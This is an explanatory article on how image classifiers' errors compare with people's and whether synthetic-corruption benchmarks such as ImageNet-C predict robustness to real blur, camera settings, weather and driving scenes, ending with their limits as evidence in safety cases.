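|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S, a small transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
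| BagNet with nine-pixel patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Changing the training pictures reduced agreement more than replacing the ResNet with a VGG or a transformer, though only slightly more on silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that flexible networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. The BagNet's low agreement suggests that design also matters when it severely limits what a network can learn.

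The next table gives averages over the study's 17 datasets. Raw agreement is the share of pictures on which the model and a person are both right or both wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Raw agreement with people | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 82.9% | 76.4% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L, 14 million images | 73.3% | 74.4% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 70.8% | 75.8% | 0.281 |
| ViT-L, 1.3 million images | 70.6% | 73.8% | 0.222 |
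| BiT ResNet-50, 14 million images | 65.4% | 71.8% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 66.5% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 50.1% | 64.9% | 0.240 |

Noisy Student had the highest accuracy and the highest raw agreement with people, but only seven of the 52 models had a lower error consistency. Adversarial training lowered accuracy but raised error consistency, from 0.178 for the network trained without attacks to 0.240 for the one trained against the strongest attacks.

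Larger training sets were associated with higher error consistency in the study's regression (p < 0.0001), but not in every family of models. The ViT-L trained on 14 million images was more accurate than the one trained on 1.3 million, but its errors were slightly less like people's.

### Twelve datasets and five

The averages combine two different patterns. On the 12 datasets where the best models were more accurate than people, such as uniform noise, more robust models did not make more human-like errors. But accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly on the five datasets where people were more accurate, such as sketches and blur. CLIP did best among the models with large training sets, closely followed by the SWSL networks, which have ordinary convolutional designs.

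Part of this split may come from the formula for $\kappa$, because the highest value a model can reach falls as its accuracy moves away from people's. Greater accuracy therefore raises that maximum when the model is less accurate than people and lowers it when the model is already ahead. Noisy Student's low score may be partly due to this. But the maximum can't explain the whole gap, because CLIP's average accuracy was close to people's and it still agreed with them less than they agreed with one another. Dividing each $\kappa$ by its maximum would help separate this effect from real differences in agreement.

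ImageNet-C includes corruptions similar to both groups. If the pattern carries over, networks' errors should become more human-like as they become more accurate on its blurred pictures, but this may not happen with its noisy pictures.

### How many pictures does a comparison need?

Error consistency is imprecise when the number of pictures is small. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), Klein and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the recorded trials and recomputing $\kappa$ for each. A simpler approximation for the standard error is

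$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{1}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{obs}}(1-p_{\text{obs}})}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures. For the observers in the earlier example, 100 pictures give a 95% interval of about −0.07 to 0.53, which includes no agreement beyond chance. With 1,000 pictures, the interval narrows to about 0.14 to 0.33.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%, because highly accurate observers make few errors to compare. They also reanalysed results from Brain-Score, a 2018 project that ranks networks by how brain-like they are, and found many of those results statistically unreliable.

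By this standard, the 2021 study's edge-drawing and silhouette datasets are small, with 160 pictures each. Averages over 17 datasets and several observers are more precise, but the published ranking has no confidence intervals, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two models may be due to chance.

### Error consistency on LAION-C

On LAION-C, the paper by Li and colleagues reports that error consistency between models and people ranges from 0 to 0.4 in the text, but from 0.15 to 0.45 in the figure caption. Either range is similar to what a 2021 study found for older models, so Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

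These values are hard to interpret for two reasons. Only one student classified each picture, so there is no way to measure how well two people would have agreed. The researchers also compared each model with a single list of all the human answers. If that list mixed the five difficulty levels, the mixing would have raised the values. For example, two observers might both be 95% accurate on easy pictures and 20% accurate on hard ones, with unrelated errors at each level. Their error consistency would be 0 at each level but about 0.58 when the pictures are combined, because both tend to succeed on easy pictures and fail on hard ones. The 2021 study avoided this by calculating $\kappa$ for each level before averaging.

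### Comparing errors at matched difficulty

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, separate easy pictures from hard ones using human accuracy. They reanalysed human answers to 14 of the 2021 datasets and tested 31 models. To put different distortions on one scale, they converted each accuracy $a$ to a logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, and calculated

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}}-\bar l_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

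where $\bar l$ is the average logit and $s$ is the standard deviation. On undistorted pictures the average was 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that lowers people's accuracy to 75% has a logit of 1.10, so its score is $(1.10-2.14)/0.28\approx-3.7$.

Xu and colleagues used a statistical clustering method to divide the scores into four ranges, which they call reference, near, far and extreme. They left the extreme range out when ranking the models because people could only guess there. They measured error consistency and also misclassification agreement, which applies the same correction for chance to the wrong answers themselves. If a person labels a picture of a cat "dog" and a network labels it "truck", error consistency counts this as agreement because both are wrong, but misclassification agreement does not because their answers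 differ.

The rankings changed with difficulty. Image-text models such as CLIP and BLIP were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks matched people's errors better than vision transformers did in the near range but worse in the far range, where the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero under strong blur and uniform noise. In the near range, several models' misclassification agreement with people was close to the level found between people. Xu and colleagues suggest that moderate damage can make a picture resemble another particular object, which misleads both people and networks. But overall, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

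The differences between model families may be due as much to training data as to design. All the convolutional networks in the ranking were trained on ImageNet, while the image-text models were trained on far larger collections. The human standard is also uncertain, because it usually comes from four people per condition, which gives six pairs to compare.

### One-way confusions

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) studies the direction of mistakes. If an observer labels 12% of cats "dog" but only 2% of dogs "cat", the confusion runs mostly one way, with a difference of 0.10. The task has 16 categories, which form 120 pairs. Breadth is the share of pairs with any such difference, and strength is the average size of the difference among the pairs that have one.

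The researchers applied these measures to the Tübingen group's 2018 data, which cover 12 kinds of distortion.

| Observers | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| All networks together | 0.535 | 0.141 |
| Networks trained on one distortion | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on mixtures of noise | 0.583 | 0.025 |

People had weak one-way confusions between many pairs of categories, while networks had fewer but much stronger ones. In an extreme case, ResNet-152 tended to answer "bottle" when the noise was strong. Training on distorted images weakened the networks' one-way confusions, but these still involved fewer pairs of categories than people's did.

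The result for strength is more reliable than the result for breadth. Breadth includes even the smallest differences, so it tends to rise with the number of recorded answers, and it was lower for individual people than for people pooled together. But every individual's average strength was between 0.024 and 0.043, well below the 0.121 to 0.154 for the ordinary convolutional networks and some of the distortion-trained ones.

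Caglar and colleagues found a similar concentration of wrong answers on ImageNet-C. They tested a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a newer convolutional network on all 1,000 classes, with three corruption families at two severities. The networks' wrong answers were concentrated on the equivalent of about 4 to 24 classes, compared with about 46 in a simulation with the same error rate but more evenly spread mistakes. The test has no human answers, so it can't show whether people would spread their mistakes more widely.

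### Have newer models become more human-like?

Newer models are more human-like in some respects. In 2021, CLIP's errors matched people's more closely than any other model's did, and image-text models again did well in Xu and colleagues' tests. On blurred pictures and drawings, models' errors have become more human-like as their accuracy has improved.

But there is little sign of a general trend. Caglar and colleagues tested 15 more modern systems, and every family had stronger and narrower one-way confusions than people. They describe six of these models, including CLIP, a BiT model and a ViT-L, as the most human-like by error consistency, but the six had an average breadth of 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people. Both figures combine all the strengths of each distortion, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. The description also fits some of the six poorly. Noisy Student,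 for example, had a low error consistency in 2021.

The 2026 papers mainly tested models that were already several years old, so they can't settle whether the newest multimodal systems make the same kinds of errors as people.

### Models of human vision or useful classifiers?

How much this matters depends on what the network is for. Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish between a tool, which is useful to science without being of scientific interest itself, and a model, which expresses a theory about the thing under study. They regard networks as excellent tools, such as for predicting protein structures and tracking animals in video. In 2023 they judged networks to be "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise objects at a glance.

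A good model of human vision should predict how many pictures people get wrong and which ones, and error consistency tests the second. The model should also explain how its parts produce the behaviour. A network could predict human errors and still explain little, because researchers can't yet interpret its decisions well. Wichmann and Geirhos accept that object recognition may be too complex for any simple model to predict. They also warn against ranking models on a single scale, because one may predict well and another explain well.

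An engineer who needs a classifier for blurred photographs has no reason to want it to make human mistakes. Li and colleagues call the high accuracy on LAION-C "reassuring" even though the models don't always work as people do, and they treat performance above the human level as a sign of less human-like vision. This position is sensible for someone choosing a classifier, since any machine that avoids people's errors must differ from them on those pictures, but it doesn't justify using the same classifier to draw conclusions about the brain.

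### When different errors help and when they harm

Different errors are useful when a person and a machine can check each other. If a network and a person are each 80% accurate on 100 pictures and have an error consistency of 0.2, similar to many of the 2021 results, they will get about seven of the same pictures wrong. The person will therefore be right on about 13 of the 20 pictures that the network gets wrong. A second network trained on the same photographs, with the same accuracy and an error consistency of 0.7 with the first, would be right on only about five of those 20, so the person is a much better second opinion.

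To benefit from the difference, someone has to decide which answer is right each time the person and the network disagree. They disagree on about 26 pictures, compared with about ten for the two networks. Choosing the wrong answer may leave the joint result no better than either alone.

Unfamiliar errors do harm when a supervisor uses intuition to decide what to check. Someone reviewing security camera pictures may check only the darkest and blurriest ones and trust the network on the rest, and so miss a mistake on a slightly noisy picture that looks easy. Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors would make a system more predictable and its failures more acceptable, though they did not test this with people supervising a model.

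Learning which mistakes a network tends to make may not help the supervisor much either. In Caglar and colleagues' data, the category that attracted the most wrong answers changed more between distortions for networks than for people. A supervisor who has learned to distrust the answer "bottle" in noise may therefore need a different rule in fog. A supervisor who classified a random sample of pictures before seeing the network's answers would catch some of these errors, including those on pictures that look easy.

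## Does an ImageNet-C score predict performance on real photographs?

A program generates all the fog, snow and blur in ImageNet-C. Someone choosing a classifier for an outdoor camera cares about real fog, but collecting and labelling enough foggy photographs for a test is slow and expensive. ImageNet-C would save much of that work if networks that do well on it also did well on photographs degraded by real weather or by the camera.

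### Effective robustness

An accurate network tends to do well on any photographs, so Taori and colleagues first estimate how accurate an ordinary model should be on unusual ones. They take models trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness, and fit a line that predicts accuracy on the unusual photographs, $\beta(x)$, from clean accuracy $x$:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=a+b\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

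A model's effective robustness $\rho$ is its actual accuracy on the unusual photographs minus this prediction:

$$\rho=\text{acc}_{\text{unusual}}-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

Suppose the fit gives $a=-0.5$ and $b=0.9$. The table applies it to four invented networks, with accuracies in percent.

| Network | Clean | Unusual, predicted | Unusual, actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
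| Ordinary | 76.0 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 0 |
| Ordinary, with method A | 76.0 | 63.1 | 66.1 | +3.0 |
| Ordinary, with method B | 70.0 | 56.5 | 60.0 | +3.5 |
| Larger network | 85.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 0 |

The larger network classifies the highest number of unusual photographs correctly, but no more than its clean accuracy predicts. Method B has the highest effective robustness, yet it makes the ordinary network less accurate on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change a method makes to accuracy on the unusual photographs. It is +3.0 for method A and −3.1 for method B. They call a method useful only if its effective and relative robustness are both positive.

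### Weak transfer to newly collected photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 with some method meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. Some test conditions were synthetic, among them 38 corruptions that include ImageNet-C's. Others used photographs that nobody had altered:

- ImageNetV2, a new test set whose makers repeated ImageNet's collection procedure
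- ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes
- frames from videos, including neighbouring frames that look alike to people but can change a network's answer
- ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong

Clean accuracy predicted the ordinary models' accuracy almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 ($r^2$ rounds to 1.00) and very well on ObjectNet (0.95). Few other models did better than their clean accuracy predicted. The main exceptions among accurate models had trained on far more data, but they beat the prediction by only one or two points on ImageNetV2, and a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million photographs did not beat it at all.

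Robustness to corruptions was a weak predictor of which models would rise above the line. Among the models that weren't ordinary, the correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. No single corruption predicted the results on all the natural test sets either. Brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most corruptions on the newly collected test sets, but training on these two corruptions didn't give models substantial effective robustness on those sets.

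On the video frames, adversarially trained networks behaved like method B in the example. Their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points on one video set, while their relative robustness averaged −8.5.

The low correlation is partly a result of the test. Almost all the models lie within a point or two of the line on ImageNetV2, so there is hardly any effective robustness for a corruption score to predict. Networks lose 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but this drop may not measure fragility. *The Many Faces of Robustness* cites an estimate that correcting for statistical bias in how the dataset was built would reduce the drop to 3.6 points.

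### Real blur and artistic renditions

*The Many Faces of Robustness*, whose first author also led the work on ImageNet-C, disputes the conclusion that gains on synthetic corruptions don't transfer to real photographs. The researchers collected 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes by searching Flickr for class names plus the word "blurry". They also built ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 classes. The table gives error in percent, and its synthetic blur column averages ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur.

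| Network | Clean photographs | Synthetic blur | Real blur | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 |
| With speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| With repainted photographs | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| Pre-trained on 14 million images | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 | 62.8 |
| With AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| With DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
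| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 | 58.7 |

The ten networks in the paper rank in nearly the same order on synthetic blur as on real blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. Higher clean accuracy can't explain the best result, which came from the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Its error rate is slightly higher than the plain ResNet-50's on clean photographs but seven points lower on blurry ones.

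Scores on synthetic blur predict the networks' order on real blur better than they predict the size of the gain. That network's 20-point improvement on synthetic blur shrinks to seven points on real blur. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate is uncertain by about three points, so the four networks between 54.2% and 54.8% are effectively tied. The paper concludes that ImageNet-C is a "controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness", but blur is the only ImageNet-C corruption it checked against real photographs.

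Results on ImageNet-R are more mixed. Pre-training on 14 million images and training with AugMix result in almost the same mCE, 65.8 and 65.3, but pre-training lowers the error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points, while AugMix lowers it by 5.0.

Two further tests in the same paper showed no useful transfer. In the first, networks learned to identify types of business from Google Street View pictures of North American shop fronts. A ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2% on North American shop fronts to 56.7% on French ones. AugMix lowered the French figure only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. In the second, networks labelled clothing in photographs that differed from the training set in size, viewpoint, zoom or how much of the garment was hidden. Augmentation helped slightly, but no more than its effect on ordinary test pictures would predict.

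### How both papers can be right

The two papers mostly tested different kinds of change. ImageNetV2 is a second collection of ordinary photographs, most of which have no blur or noise for a robust network to overcome. Blurry photographs contain the damage that the networks had learned to handle. French shop fronts differ in architecture, which training on distorted images would not teach.

The papers agree where they overlap. Taori and colleagues tested the DeepAugment models on ImageNet-R and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the version combined with AugMix. They claimed that an average over corruptions doesn't measure robustness to natural changes in general, and the results from France support this. *The Many Faces of Robustness* disproves only the stronger claim that training on synthetic changes never helps with natural ones.

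This pattern also fits Mintun and colleagues' results on augmentation. Performance seems to depend more on whether a change affects the network in the same way as the training pictures than on whether the change is natural or synthetic.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) suggests that the same difficulty applies to pre-trained models. It compares datasets in which researchers control the change between training and test images with real collections of wildlife, satellite and medical images. Pre-training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 60.1% to 82.6% on the controlled datasets, but only from 52.6% to 67.8% on the real ones. None of these datasets is ImageNet-C, so the result is indirect evidence about its scores.

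### Corruptions that follow the scene

ImageNet-C's programs treat a photograph as a flat picture. Its fog is no thicker over a distant hill than over a nearby car. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, used the distance to each point in the scene to make corruptions more realistic. Their fog follows the standard optical formula

$$I=R\,e^{-kd}+A\,(1-e^{-kd})$$

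where $R$ is the colour of the object, $A$ is the colour of the fog, $d$ is the distance and $k$ is the fog's thickness. If $k$ is 0.02 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 82% of its own light, and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. In the same way, their motion blur is weaker for distant objects, and their focus blur leaves part of the scene sharp. The full set has 20 corruptions, a few of which, such as low-light noise, don't use distance.

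ImageNet photographs have no depth data, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth with another network. They then ran models from the ImageNet-C leaderboard on the new pictures. The overall ranking was similar, with some exceptions. Training on learned noise scores better than AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two did about equally well on the new pictures. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helped much less than it does on ImageNet-C.

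These pictures are still computed, so Kar and colleagues checked their realism by comparing their focus blur with that of Adobe After Effects, a commercial editing program. When a network estimated the orientation of surfaces, its errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. ImageNet-C's defocus blur matched After Effects less well. The new blur is therefore a better imitation of high-quality rendering, but the comparison doesn't test how well either benchmark predicts results on photographs from a camera.

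### Changes made by a real camera

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, used a camera to corrupt images. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly, with the ceiling lights on or off and with different settings for light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images, some too dark or too bright to show anything useful.

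They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways. The table gives its accuracy in percent on the same 200 classes throughout.

| Fine-tuning pictures | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, cropped and flipped | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, with simple colour edits | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, with AugMix and DeepAugment too | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Half camera captures, cropped and flipped | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
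| Half camera captures, with all the edits | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Adding AugMix and DeepAugment to the simple edits raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on the camera's pictures in ImageNet-ES by 1.3. Training on the camera's pictures raised accuracy by about six points on ImageNet-ES and less than one on ImageNet-C. The 1.3-point loss is small for a test based on 1,000 original photographs, and the networks had few pictures to fine-tune on, so the evidence that AugMix and DeepAugment did not help on ImageNet-ES is stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

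ImageNet-ES ranks very different models in a more familiar order. With the camera on automatic exposure, a ResNet-50 scored 32.2%, a ResNet-152 41.1%, the larger of two OpenCLIP models 79.1% and the largest DINOv2 84.3%. This OpenCLIP model and DINOv2 have the same clean accuracy, 94.7%, and DINOv2 also leads on ImageNet-C. A ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix reached 53.3%, but it was also trained on more images, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

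The camera settings mattered as much as the model. With the lights on, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 4.5% at the worst setting to 79.0% at the best. Baek and colleagues chose the best setting using the test labels, which a deployed camera wouldn't have. Still, the range suggests that better exposure could prevent many errors that robust training is meant to fix.

A glowing screen also reflects light differently from a solid object, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge. A follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), introduced a second set with more varied lighting. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), this set uses six lighting conditions and printed pictures, which don't glow but are still flat. Its test set has 192,000 images, three times as many as the first.

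### Roads in bad weather

Driving is the most common reason to want a network that works in snow and fog, and a car has to locate objects as well as name them. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the 15 corruptions to three object-detection datasets and scored detectors by average precision, which rewards finding the objects and penalises false alarms.

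On corrupted images, the same detector design kept 60% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC, a set of fairly simple pictures; 50% on COCO, a general collection of everyday scenes; and 33% on Cityscapes, which shows streets with many small objects. How much a corruption lowers the score depends heavily on the task, so a drop measured on ImageNet can't be assumed to hold for street scenes.

Detectors that scored higher on clean COCO pictures mostly scored higher on corrupted ones too, but the network that first processes the image had a separate effect. On clean pictures, a detector with a more elaborate final stage scored 40.4, while a simpler detector built on a deeper network scored 38.5. On corrupted pictures, the simpler detector scored slightly higher, 20.9 to 20.1.

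Michaelis and colleagues also trained detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in rain, in snow and at night. They report that detectors that improved on the synthetic corruptions were also more robust to real weather. Their evidence on fog is less direct, because they used Foggy Cityscapes, where the fog is carefully simulated.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared networks' performance on synthetic and real corruptions in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. They took networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on the 15 corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table gives the correlation between the networks' scores on the two sets.

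| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic frost predicted results in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real conditions it predicts. The weak result for night is unsurprising, since ImageNet-C's brightness corruption lightens pictures.

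Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that photographing bad weather is unnecessary, but the table doesn't support this for fog or night. The researchers also compared raw scores, so even the overall correlation of 0.76 may come largely from some networks being better at everything. Estimating effective robustness would show whether the synthetic test predicts anything that the clean Cityscapes score doesn't. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) makes the same comparison with ACDC and reaches the same conclusion, but it also uses raw scores, so it adds little independent support.

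### ImageNet-C as evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An ImageNet-C score is easy to obtain and gives evidence of how a network handles unfamiliar pictures, so it can help a developer narrow down a list of candidate networks. It is much weaker support for a safety case's claim about how often the finished system will fail.

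An average score can hide the conditions a network handles worst. Rusak and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 29.1% accuracy across the corruptions but only 5.8% in fog. In a self-driving car, high accuracy on pixelated images wouldn't make up for failing in fog. Agnihotri and colleagues found that a network's lowest score on any of the 15 corruptions correlated slightly better with its performance in real conditions than its average did.

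Equal weights cause a different problem, since the 15 corruptions aren't equally common anywhere. In the full results of *The Many Faces of Robustness*, a ResNet-50 trained with speckle noise has an mCE of 68.3, slightly better than ResNet-152's 69.3. But ResNet-152 does better on all 12 corruptions outside the noise family, including all four weather corruptions. For a daytime camera that takes low-noise pictures in bad weather, the benchmark ranks these two networks in the wrong order.

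Weighting each corruption by how often it occurs would correct the ranking but could hide rare dangers even more. If a network is wrong on 10% of clear pictures and 60% of foggy ones, and fog is present 2% of the time, its overall error is only 11%. The errors in fog would also happen on the same morning, in every car on the road. A safety case therefore needs a separate error limit for each dangerous condition and an estimate of how often that condition occurs.

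Publishing a score also encourages developers to tune their systems to it. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) study the effects of turning a broad requirement such as robustness into a number and then optimising it. They define specification overfitting as improving on the chosen measure at the expense of the main task or other measures. The fine-tuning results on ImageNet-ES are a mild case, if the small loss on camera pictures is real.

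The speckle-noise network shows how easily a score can improve without much benefit elsewhere. Its mCE is 8.4 points lower than the plain ResNet-50's, but nearly three quarters of that reduction comes from the three noise corruptions, and its clean error is slightly higher.

Roth and colleagues reviewed 74 influential papers that measure such additional requirements. Sixty-two tried to improve the measure and 48 examined the effect on other measures, but 59 gave no advice on how developers should use the results. The sample favours highly cited work and covers language and other fields as well as vision, so the counts describe general research habits more than work on corruption.

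Regulation could strengthen the incentive. Roth and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A system that meets the relevant standard counts as meeting the requirement unless someone shows otherwise. If a standard set a pass mark on an average like ImageNet-C's, a developer could reach it by training on noisy images and have little reason to test in real fog.

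The review's categories suggest a better procedure, in which developers report several measures of the same requirement and check performance on important subgroups as well as the average. For a driving system, developers would use synthetic corruptions to choose a network, then test it on data from real fog, snow and darkness that they hadn't used to choose it, and report each condition separately.
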